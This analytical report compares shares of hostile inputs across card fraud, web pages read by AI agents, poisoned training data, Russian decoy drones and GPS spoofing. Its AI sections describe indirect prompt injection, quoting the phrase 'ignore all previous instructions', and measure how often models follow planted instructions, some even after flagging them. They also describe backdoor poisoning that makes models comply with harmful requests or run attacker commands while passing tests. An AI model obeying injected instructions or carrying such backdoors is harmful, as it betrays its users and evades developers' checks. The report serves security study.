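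Log-in attackers are also at step one. They choose the password and the timing, and they can disguise where their attempts come from by sending them through other people's home internet connections. They don't control the site's list of passwords or, usually, the user's phone. The senders of traffic to a network telescope have no more control, even though they produce everything it records. They decide what to send and when, but the researchers choose which addresses to watch and can add new ones that the senders don't know about.

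## Web pages and training documents: when a tiny hostile share is enough

A mail server can cope when 80% of its input is hostile, but other systems may be at risk when the share is a few millionths. Researchers have measured this in two cases, both involving language models. In the first, AI agents that read the web sometimes come across instructions that a page's author wrote for them. In the second, attackers can plant documents in the text that developers use to train a model.

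### Instructions on web pages

An AI agent that browses the web combines its user's request with the text of the pages it opens. It has no reliable way to separate instructions from information, so a page that contains "ignore all previous instructions" followed by a new task may divert it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from the page, not the user.

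In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues counted such instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 typical phrases and got 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers checked the matches by hand, reviewing similar ones as a group, and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages. That is about 8 pages per million, roughly a nineteenth of the fraud rate for European card payments.

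This figure is a lower bound on the number of instructions because a phrase search misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages that require a log-in, and a site can show an instruction to AI agents and send ordinary crawlers a page without it.

But many of the instructions are not attacks. Khodayari and colleagues sorted a larger collection of 15,387 instructions, including some found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of these, 4,093 were meant to protect data, for example by telling AI systems not to train on the page. Another 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The largest group, 8,469 instructions, was meant to make AI systems produce random numbers or other garbage, but the categories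 overlap, and some of these instructions also served to keep scrapers away.

An instruction that a site owner writes to protect a page can count as hostile for one AI system and not for another. If a company scrapes the site against the owner's wishes, the owner is its opponent and wrote the instruction to spoil its output. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise the same page has no quarrel with the owner, so the page does not add to that assistant's hostile share.

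Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, and over half of those were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but visitors never see. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in a header as genuine. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) reports a separate scan of 217 million responses for the security company Signals Corps, which found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents but only 30 injection attempts. The two scans used different criteria, so their totals aren't comparable, but Andrews's result shows that messages to AI agents are usually not attempts to hijack them.

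Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and had people check the results. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents out. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments.

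Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would roughly triple in a year, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Google gave no totals, so we can't calculate the malicious share from the growth. Even if all 8 pages per million were malicious and that number tripled, the share would still be well below the card fraud rate.

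There are some signs of organised activity. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another company, Forcepoint, saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of shared tools, but that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their collection. So much copying should make filtering easier for now, as it does with spam.

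### How often models follow them

An instruction on a web page does no harm unless the model follows it. Khodayari and colleagues collected 100 web pages that each already contained a different instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
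|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate for any group was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think the other formats help because, unlike plain text, they preserve clues that the instruction was hidden from human readers, such as tiny type or placement in a comment.

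Some of the apparent resistance came from failed runs, because HTML code and full server responses were often too long for the model to process and it produced nothing useful. But leaving out the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, and snapshots had a low rate with few failures, so structure does seem to help. In six cases, a model recognised an attack and pointed out the instruction, but followed it anyway.

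These rates apply only to summaries. An agent that can send email or spend money might be easier or harder to divert, and diverting it would have worse consequences.

### From a share to a chance of exposure

An agent may read many pages, so a small share per page can become a large chance overall. Let p be the share of pages that contain an instruction and k the number of pages the agent reads. If it picks pages at random, it avoids every instruction with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it meets at least one is

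1 − (1 − p)^k.

At 8 pages per million, an agent that reads 1,000 random pages has about a 0.8% chance of encountering an instruction. The chance rises to about 55% for 100,000 pages and above 99.9% for a million.

The share also depends on the unit counted. By the same formula, an agent that reads 20 random pages for each task would encounter an instruction in about 0.016% of its tasks, which is almost exactly the European card fraud rate. Counting by task is arguably fairer, because the user wants an answer to the whole task.

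To estimate successful diversions instead of encounters, we can multiply p by the fraction of instructions that the model follows. At the plain-text average of 3.9%, the chance of at least one diversion in 100,000 pages is about 3%, compared with a 55% chance of at least one encounter. A service whose agents read 100 million random pages a day would still encounter about 800 instructions daily and follow about 31 of them.

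Whether 31 diversions a day matter depends on how much damage they do. Raff and colleagues' cost model gives a rough answer if we add a weight for that damage. If diversions were no worse than ordinary errors, a defence that prevented them all would justify giving up less than 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. If each did 10,000 times as much damage, the defence would justify giving up about 0.3 percentage points. So a tiny share of hostile inputs can justify some loss of accuracy, but only when successful attacks are very damaging.

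All these figures are for pages chosen at random, but agents don't choose pages that way. The affected pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), an average of 34 pages each. If an agent read 1,000 pages by picking ten hosts at random and reading 100 pages on each, it would have only ten chances to land on an affected host. Its chance of meeting an instruction would be at most about 0.01%, compared with 0.8% for 1,000 pages picked independently.

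An agent's exposure also varies with its task. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp rise beyond the top 100,000. Rates were higher on job listings and shopping sites, even among some of the more popular domains, and lower on banking and air travel sites. An agent that screens job advertisements is therefore probably more exposed than one that books flights.

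The average share of hostile inputs is most misleading when an attacker can steer the agent. Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("the domain is dead, but the search engine remembers it"), describes 36 addresses where an attacker could plant commands for AI agents because search still pointed to lapsed domains. Nobody had shown that attackers were exploiting this on a large scale. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that instructions can also enter through the other data or tools an assistant uses, so an attacker may not need a public web page.

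If q is the chance that the attacker gets the agent to open a particular page, the total chance of exposure becomes

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^k.

With 1,000 random pages and a q of 10%, the result is about 10.7%, nearly all of it from the one page. Adding that page to the 1.2 billion in the sample would raise the average share by less than one in a billion. A web-wide share is therefore useful for estimating the risk to an agent that visits pages at random, but not much use for one that someone has targeted. The same would apply to a military system that reads public websites, if an enemy could guess which ones.

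### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, so an outsider may be able to plant documents in the training data. One aim of such poisoning is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Researchers used to describe the attacker's resources as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models should be safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more documents.

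Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They gave each size the standard amount of data, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

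The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share in the largest model as in the smallest, it would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered an increase of 50 a sign of noticeable damage, and the increase exceeded 200 in every model trained with 250 poisoned documents. They trained each combination three times, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

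Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of data, and the backdoor still worked about equally well. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution by clean data, but that wouldn't explain this result, because each comparison kept the model size the same. In another experiment they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, yet success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

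The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. This time the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A likely explanation is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so the model doesn't learn any other response to it from them. Among the documents that contain the trigger, the hostile share is close to 100%, whether the collection has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The overall share is small because it also counts documents that don't affect the backdoor.

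### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors, and more complex behaviour might need more poisoned documents. They didn't establish whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic fine-tuning. Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

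Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder case, in which an agent runs an attacker's command when it sees the trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then gave each a full course of clean fine-tuning. They let the final agent attempt each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command.

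None of the five runs with 250 documents had any success after fine-tuning. With 2,500 documents, the best of four runs succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor, though the experiment doesn't show whether the harder behaviour or the extra training was the reason.

Three of their runs used 50,000 documents and the same trigger, with more training data for the larger models.

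| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the count nor the share predicts these results, since the count was the same in all three runs and the highest success rate came at the middle share. But each figure is from a single run, and Hu and colleagues' repeated runs varied a lot. Three runs of the largest model with the same trigger and a poisoned share of 0.1% had success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

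Model size had a clearer effect. When models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, the more effective of two triggers worked on average 13.1% of the time in the smallest, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The count and share of poisoned data were the same for all three, so an army that knew both would still not know how vulnerable its model was.

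In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of model size when they tried to make a model favour one company over its rival. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in their smallest model and 19.0 in their largest. After fine-tuning, the increases shrank to 7.4 and 2.6 points. This attack had no trigger, so ordinary text may have done more to correct it.

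Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach the training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that an attacker could get text through on about 0.13% of crawled pages. Planting 250 documents would therefore mean trying about 190,000 pages, so even a small number of hostile documents in the final data can take a large effort. The estimate relies on one set of filters, and it may be too high because websites can block automated comments in ways that the archived pages don't show.

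### Counts and shares

The share matters more when the damage is general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned data worsened a model's predictions of ordinary text. They compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and training, and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cε^a,

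where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a were 0.5, cutting the share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth. If a were 2, it would cut the damage to a ten-thousandth. Halder and colleagues found that both a and C changed with the model's size and the length of training, so there is no single exchange rate between share and damage. But adding clean data does dilute this kind of harm.

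Adding clean data barely helps against a simple backdoor once there are enough poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, which used civilian models, the number needed was between 100 and 250. This looks like a threshold in the count rather than the share, whereas theoretical limits on learning from corrupted data usually depend on the corrupted fraction.

The web agents raise a different problem, because the number of hostile pages matters less than which agents encounter them. For both kinds of system, a low average share of hostile inputs is weak evidence of safety. If only one in a million of a military system's inputs were hostile, that alone wouldn't show that its opponent was less dangerous than a spammer.

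### Drift and scene control

The instructions on web pages have changed slowly so far. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages and found the instruction on 93% of those from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. These figures measure only how long the instructions had already been there. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were missing, although some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page. Most of the instructions were fixed text, with little sign that their writers were reacting to particular defences.

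A site owner who writes an instruction on their own page is at step one of the scene-control scale, and someone who plants one in another site's comments is at step two. Steering can raise the level for a single task. If a user asks an agent to summarise one page that the attacker wrote, the attacker controls everything the agent reads for that task.

People who poison training data are also at step two, since they add documents to a collection that the developer assembles. But they have unusual control over timing. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger could test such a model at length and see nothing wrong. The attacker may be able to choose when the backdoor first appears.

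## Drone attacks on Ukraine: weapons mixed with decoys

Russia sends cheap decoys towards Ukraine among its armed drones, making something harmless look harmful, whereas most of the attackers described so far have tried to do the opposite. Many of the armed drones are Shaheds, which fly to a target and explode. They are an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. The best-known decoys are the Gerbera and the Parodiya. Their main purpose is to distract and exhaust the air defences, and some also film what they fly over, according to Anokhin (2026) in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security.

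### The sorting task

Air defence crews have to sort tracks, which are series of radar detections that seem to come from one moving object. Some tracks come from armed drones, some from decoys, and others from things like birds, friendly jets and Ukraine's own interceptor drones.

Shooting at a decoy wastes ammunition, while ignoring an armed drone may get people killed. Let q be the probability that a track is an armed drone, D the damage it would do and c the cost of a shot. If shots always hit, shooting is worthwhile whenever qD > c. If an armed drone would do 20 times as much damage as a shot costs, crews should fire at any track with more than a 5% chance of being armed, so a decoy doesn't have to be very convincing to draw fire.

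If crews can't tell armed drones from decoys and fire at everything, they use 1/q shots for every armed drone, where q is the share of drones that are armed. That is about 1.7 shots if 60% are armed and 2.2 if 46% are. A perfect classifier would save the shots fired at decoys, which matters most when ammunition is short.

People still do much of this work. Moroziuk (2026), in *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up*, describes how radar stations and other sensors pass information to command posts, which tell each crew a drone's direction, altitude and distance. The crew then has to find the drone with its own equipment, because the reported position is often slightly off. Crews may fire only within set sectors, partly to protect friendly aircraft. One gunner said he had five seconds to engage a target.

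The clearest public figure for AI in this fight measures interception, not how well AI tells weapons from decoys. In the *Ukraine Military Situation Report* from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Kasapoğlu (2026) reports that interceptor drones averaged a 70% success rate against Shaheds in May 2026, and that some AI-assisted units claimed up to 95%. Comparing the best units with the average exaggerates what AI adds. Also, an AI system that only steers an interceptor towards a target someone has chosen doesn't decide whether that target is a decoy.

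Detection is also partly automated. StrategyPage's *The Russian October Air Campaign In Ukraine* describes Sky Fortress, a network of nearly 10,000 mobile phones on poles that listen for Gerans. Operators at a command post use the data to locate the drones and direct gun trucks. The figures below therefore describe what reaches Ukraine's air defence as a whole, including its human crews, rather than the inputs of any one AI system.

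### How many are decoys

Russia launched 5,131 of these drones in December 2025, and Anokhin classifies 3,065 of them as strike drones. The other 2,066, or 40%, were decoys, compared with 42% in October and 38% in November. Yurii Ihnat, the spokesman for Ukraine's air force, also gave a rough split of 60 to 40 (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*).

It is hard to say whether the share was stable before that autumn. Ukrainian officials began publishing approximate numbers of strike drones only on 8 September 2025. Anokhin uses the same estimate, 59% of launches, for every earlier month of the year, so his estimates would not show any change during those months.

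False alarms are much less of a problem here than for card filters because so many of the drones are armed. If a classifier recognised 95% of December's strike drones and mistook 10% of the decoys for strike drones, about 93% of its alarms would be real, compared with 1.4% for the card filter at the European fraud rate. But it would miss 153 armed drones that month.

Nightly figures varied a good deal around the monthly average. Anokhin gives launch figures for the five December nights when the smallest proportion of drones got through.

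| Night in December 2025 | Drones launched | Strike drones | Decoy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 653 | 300 | 54% |
| 12–13 | 460 | 270 | 41% |
| 13–14 | 138 | 85 | 38% |
| 22–23 | 635 | 400 | 37% |
| 26–27 | 519 | 300 | 42% |

Anokhin finds that large attacks usually contain a higher share of decoys, and that the share can fall to 20% in small, targeted attacks. But the attack with 635 drones had a slightly lower decoy share than the one with 138. The counts of strike drones are also rounded, so if the true count for 5–6 December was between 275 and 325, decoys made up between 50% and 58% of that attack.

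The decoy share seems to have fallen somewhat in 2026. Kasapoğlu gives 39% for March in an April edition of his report. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, excerpted on the website ThreatCluster, counts 4,335 strike drones among 6,583 launches in April, which leaves 34% as decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) cites the analyst Clément Molin's estimate of 30–40% for May.

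### What counts as a decoy

These percentages count every drone that isn't a strike drone as a decoy, which can cause errors in both directions. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 15, 2026* (2026) records an overnight attack with 324 drones, about 250 of them Shaheds. The remaining 74 included Italmas drones, another type of attack drone, so fewer than 23% of the drones that night were decoys. On the other hand, Anokhin notes that some decoys carry small explosive charges.

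Officials may also have changed how they classify the drones. Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), a newsletter's tally of the air war, judges that Russia probably used few decoys in November 2026 and names the Parodiya as the main type. Ukraine's General Staff, quoted in Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026) ("this week air defence neutralised 83% of the Russian drones that attacked Ukraine"), lists the Gerbera with the strike drones and calls only the Parodiya an imitator. If officials used to count Gerberas as decoys, counting them as strike drones would lower the official decoy share even if Russia kept launching the same mix of drones.

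All these launch and interception figures ultimately come from Ukraine, which has reasons to make its defences look effective. AFP's *Russia Fired Record Number of Drones at Ukraine in April* (2026) gives the same total of 6,583 as the Institute for Science and International Security, but this isn't independent confirmation, because AFP added up the air force's daily reports and the institute also relied on official data.

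Another Ukrainian count gives a rough idea of how well the defenders tell decoys from weapons. According to Odessa Journal's *In November 2025, Ukraine’s Air Defense Forces destroyed 9,707 aerial targets*, Ukraine's air defenses destroyed 2,939 Shahed strike drones that month. Anokhin counts 3,355 strike drones and 2,092 decoys launched, with 4,621 interceptions of the two types combined. If both sources define strike drones the same way, Ukraine stopped 88% of the strike drones and 80% of the decoys.

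That gap is small, perhaps because crews often couldn't tell the difference, or because they could but thought it safer to shoot. The calculation is fragile, though, because Anokhin's hits and interceptions always add up exactly to the number of launches, so they don't account for drones that crashed on their own.

### Three shares for one night

The hostile share depends heavily on what one counts, as the night of 5–6 December illustrates. Let N be the number of radar tracks that night that were not drones in the attack, including birds, friendly aircraft and Russian missiles.

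| Inputs counted as hostile | All inputs counted | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone in the attack | Drones in the attack | 653 / 653 | 100% |
| Decoys | Drones in the attack | 353 / 653 | 54% |
| Decoys | All radar tracks | 353 / (653 + N) | Unknown |

The figure of 100% is true by definition, just as a folder containing only spam is 100% spam. It also counts every armed drone as crafted, whether or not Russia tried to mislead the defence about it, for example by giving it a deceptive route. Nobody outside the two armies knows how many armed drones involved such deception, so the crafted share of the attack lies somewhere between 54% and 100%.

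Public data are enough to calculate the 54% if Ukraine's own counts are roughly right, but they don't include N, which we would need to calculate the hostile share for an AI system that reads raw radar data. If N was 1,000, decoys made up 21% of the tracks. At 10,000 the share falls to 3.3%, and at 100,000 to 0.35%, which is still over 20 times the European card fraud rate. These figures assume one track per object, but several radars may each produce a track of the same drone.

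A large N would bring back the false alarms. Suppose the classifier again recognises 95% of armed drones and mistakes 10% of decoys for them. On 5–6 December, 285 of its 320 alarms would be real, or 89%. If it also had to judge 100,000 other tracks and mistook 1% of them for armed drones, it would raise another 1,000 false alarms, and only 22% of the total would be real. As with the mail servers, earlier filtering changes the hostile share. Software that removes birds first leaves a much higher share for the next stage.

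The Odessa Journal reports a broader count of 9,707 aerial targets that Ukraine destroyed in November 2025, including 361 reconnaissance drones and 6,288 drones of "other types". Anokhin counts 2,092 decoys, so even if Ukraine destroyed all of them, they were at most 22% of the targets destroyed. The total still excludes birds, friendly aircraft and everything that got through Ukraine's defenses.

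Including the drones used near the front would lower the share of decoys much further. Katola (2026) reports in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* a daily count about 32 times the General Staff's late-November average of 273 Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas. If 40% of those 273 were decoys, the decoys would make up about 1% of the larger count. A system that protects Kyiv and one that protects a trench could therefore face very different shares of hostile inputs on the same day.

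### The switch to jets

The jet-powered share of Russia's drones has grown quickly in 2026. The head of a Ukrainian defence industry association estimated it at about 15% in June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). In October it was about 46%, based on Ihnat's figures of more than 4,000 jet drones and 4,740 with propellers (Rushton, 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*).

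If we sort the drones only into jets and others, the total variation distance between the two months is 0.31. Aachen's mail changed by at least 0.327 between September 2024 and September 2025. Drift of this size therefore also occurs outside war, although the drones changed in four months and the mail in twelve. The comparison also makes the drones' change look larger relative to the mail's, because the mail figure includes honest messages while the drone figure covers only the attackers. The switch to jets would be a smaller change if measured among all radar tracks.

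The October total is uncertain. Owl Insight's night-time count implies only 5,984 launches that month, probably because it leaves out daytime attacks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says* reports 4,859 drones destroyed. That count and Ihnat's total don't cover the same types of drone, so dividing one by the other, which gives only 56%, isn't a reliable measure of the interception rate. The mix of drones also varies between attacks. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* reports that over 80% of the 97 drones in a daytime attack on 1 October were jet-powered.

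In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) think Russia was reacting to Ukraine's defences. Ukraine greatly expanded its use of interceptor drones in the spring, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russian launches then declined, before the number of jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July. These drones reach up to 600 kilometres per hour, which makes them hard for interceptors to catch.

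The timing fits, but Russia had already been working on jets. Ukrainian intelligence published a picture of a jet-powered Geran-3 in September 2025, and Anokhin noted more frequent reports of jets by the end of that year. The interceptors may have sped up a change that Russia had already planned.

### How the mix changes the success rate

Jets are harder to stop, so the mix of drones affects the overall interception rate. Suppose Ukraine stops 77% of jets and 91% of other drones, which are close to the General Staff's figures for 22–28 November 2026. If j is the fraction of drones that are jets, the overall rate is

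0.77j + 0.91(1 − j) = 0.91 − 0.14j.

When jets make up 10% of the drones, Ukraine stops 89.6% of all drones. When they make up 46%, it stops only about 84.6%, even though its interception rate for each type is unchanged. The share that gets through rises by almost half, from 10.4% to 15.4%.

In the actual week, jets were 1,126 of just over 1,900 drones, or about 59%. With that share, the formula gives an overall interception rate of 82.7%, close to the 83% that the General Staff reported. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia’s jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that 255 jets and about 70 other drones got through, so jets made up almost four-fifths of the drones that escaped.

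A developer who watched only the overall rate might think the software had gotten worse and retrain it, when the problem was a shortage of weapons that can catch a jet. A bank could make the same mistake about its card filter when the fraud rate falls.

Interception rates for each type of drone have also changed. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reports that Ukraine stopped about 55% of the 2,730 jet-powered drones launched in September. By 6 December its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% or more, and at 95–100% for ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. With rates of 80% and 95%, and jets at 46% of launches, Ukraine would stop 88.1% of all drones, compared with 89.6% at the lower rates with few jets. A defence can therefore improve against every type of drone and still let a larger proportion through,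 if more of the drones are of the type that is harder to stop.

Better sorting probably explains little of the improvement against jet drones. Drapatyi said F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine destroys, and that their air-to-air missiles are in short supply.

### A decoy with a warhead

Besides switching to jets, Russia has also armed a version of the Gerbera, which was originally a cheap decoy. Rushton reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, has identified an enlarged model, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead, a range of 1,200 kilometres and a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors.

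Suppose a classifier has learned that anything shaped like a Gerbera is a decoy, and crews save ammunition by letting 100 such drones pass. If Russia replaces six of them with armed versions that look the same on radar, the mix of shapes doesn't change, so the total variation distance between the inputs before and after is zero. But each of the 100 now has a 6% chance of being armed. If an armed drone does damage worth 20 times the cost of a shot, the crews should now fire at all 100, so the 94 remaining decoys draw fire that they didn't before.

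Banks face the same difficulty when fraudsters trick customers into sending them money. The Gerbera-2 may be easier to detect than the example suggests, because its 3-metre wingspan makes it larger than the original. Some decoys already carried small charges in 2025, so identifying a drone as a decoy did not reliably mean it was harmless.

Ukraine can examine drones that come down on its territory, while a bank may wait months for a customer to report a fraud. HUR was able to describe the Gerbera-2 because it had wreckage to examine. But crews often have to decide how to respond before they have such evidence. In June, the industry association's head said it was hard to tell which model of jet drone was approaching unless someone shot it down.

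### Scene control

Russia is at step three of the scene-control scale because it controls most of the objects that matter. It decides how many drones to send, which types, by what routes and when. Re: Russia's *A War of Attrition in The Skies* describes attacks that come in waves for most of a day and hit several regions at once. Military analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko believes that Russia held back launches for about ten days before its record raid in March 2026. A defence that learned from those quiet days would have predicted the raid poorly.

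Launch sites limit this control. Russia used seven in early 2025 and has reportedly added at least two since. In the attack of 23–24 March, it needed almost a full day to launch 948 drones.

Decoys can also help Russia learn how the defence works. Militarnyi reports that some carry reconnaissance equipment or transponders, and that they help locate Ukrainian radars. Anokhin adds that more of the drones now have cameras and radio modems, which let operators change a drone's course during the flight. This is closer to spammers' probing than an army can usually get, although a spammer can test thousands of messages for almost nothing.

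Ukraine has several ways to check a track, so Russia is not at step four. Ukraine can compare radar with microphones and thermal cameras, or send a pilot to look. Russia can make some of these checks less useful. A soldier told Moroziuk that crews can hear a propeller drone coming, but a jet may be almost overhead before they hear it. Clouds can hide drones from thermal cameras, and Russia can choose to attack on a cloudy night.

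Ukraine also has some control over the scene because it can jam the drones' satellite navigation, although Anokhin reports that newer antennas make the drones more resistant to jamming.

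## Satellite navigation: false signals that reach civilian and military users alike

Armies broadcast false satellite navigation signals to mislead drones and missiles, and the same signals reach airliners and ships. Civilian and military systems can therefore receive the same crafted input, whereas card-fraud filters and air defences share no inputs.

### How a receiver finds its position

GPS, the American system, is the best known of several. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver multiplies a signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. But the receiver's clock is imperfect, and an error of a millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to every distance. For each satellite i, the receiver therefore measures

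dᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + b,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position and b is the clock error expressed as a distance. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Spoofing means sending a receiver false signals that fit a different position. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes a simple method of picking up real signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. The delay is the same for every satellite, so it changes only the receiver's calculated clock offset, b. The calculated position, x, is the place where the spoofer's antenna picked up the signals.

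Jamming drowns the real signals in noise, which takes little power because those signals are faint after travelling over 20,000 kilometres. *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), published by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, reports measurements around the Baltic in which even the weakest interference was about ten times as strong as the strongest satellite signal. Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop working, but spoofing may trigger no warning, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published by the airlines' trade association, IATA.

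Only spoofing produces crafted inputs in the strict sense, because jamming removes inputs. Jamming can still raise the hostile share. If a receiver gets 90 genuine signals and 10 false ones, and jamming blocks 80 of the genuine ones, the hostile share rises from 10% to 50%.

### How many flights receive false signals

Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks GPS interference, estimates that it affects around 900 flights a day (Hunt, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, CNN, April 2026). IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) counts 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 106,000 a day. Interference therefore affects about 0.85% of flights worldwide, more than 50 times the European card fraud rate.

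A second estimate is similar. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article, cites a figure of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025 from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times that. This would be 300,000 incidents, or 0.78% of the world's flights. The agreement may be a coincidence, since EASA's reports probably come mostly from Europe.

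The share is much higher in some regions. According to ICAO's paper, Russian interference affected 27.4% of flights in the airspace of Poland, Sweden, Finland and the Baltic states in April 2025, and over 42% in parts of that airspace. Long-haul operators told Aviation Week that almost every flight from Europe to the Middle East and Asia-Pacific encounters interference.

These regional figures include jamming, so we can't simply divide them by 0.85%. In April 2025, interference affected 41,282 flights around the Baltic, or about 1,376 a day, which is more than Figuet's figure for the whole world. His count must be narrower and is probably mostly spoofing. A better comparison for the regional figures is IATA's provisional rate of 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025. If no flight lost the signal more than once, 5.7% of flights were affected.

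| Flights | Any interference | Mostly spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | about 5.7% or less | about 0.85% |
| Baltic region, April 2025 | 27.4% | unknown |
| Worst parts of the Baltic region | over 42% | unknown |
| Europe to the Middle East and Asia-Pacific | almost 100% | unknown |

A Baltic flight was therefore about five times as likely to encounter interference as the average flight, and a flight from Europe to the Middle East or Asia-Pacific at least 17 times as likely. The spoofing share probably varies just as widely. If all 900 of Figuet's flights were on routes that carry a tenth of the world's traffic, the share would be 8.5% on those routes and zero elsewhere.

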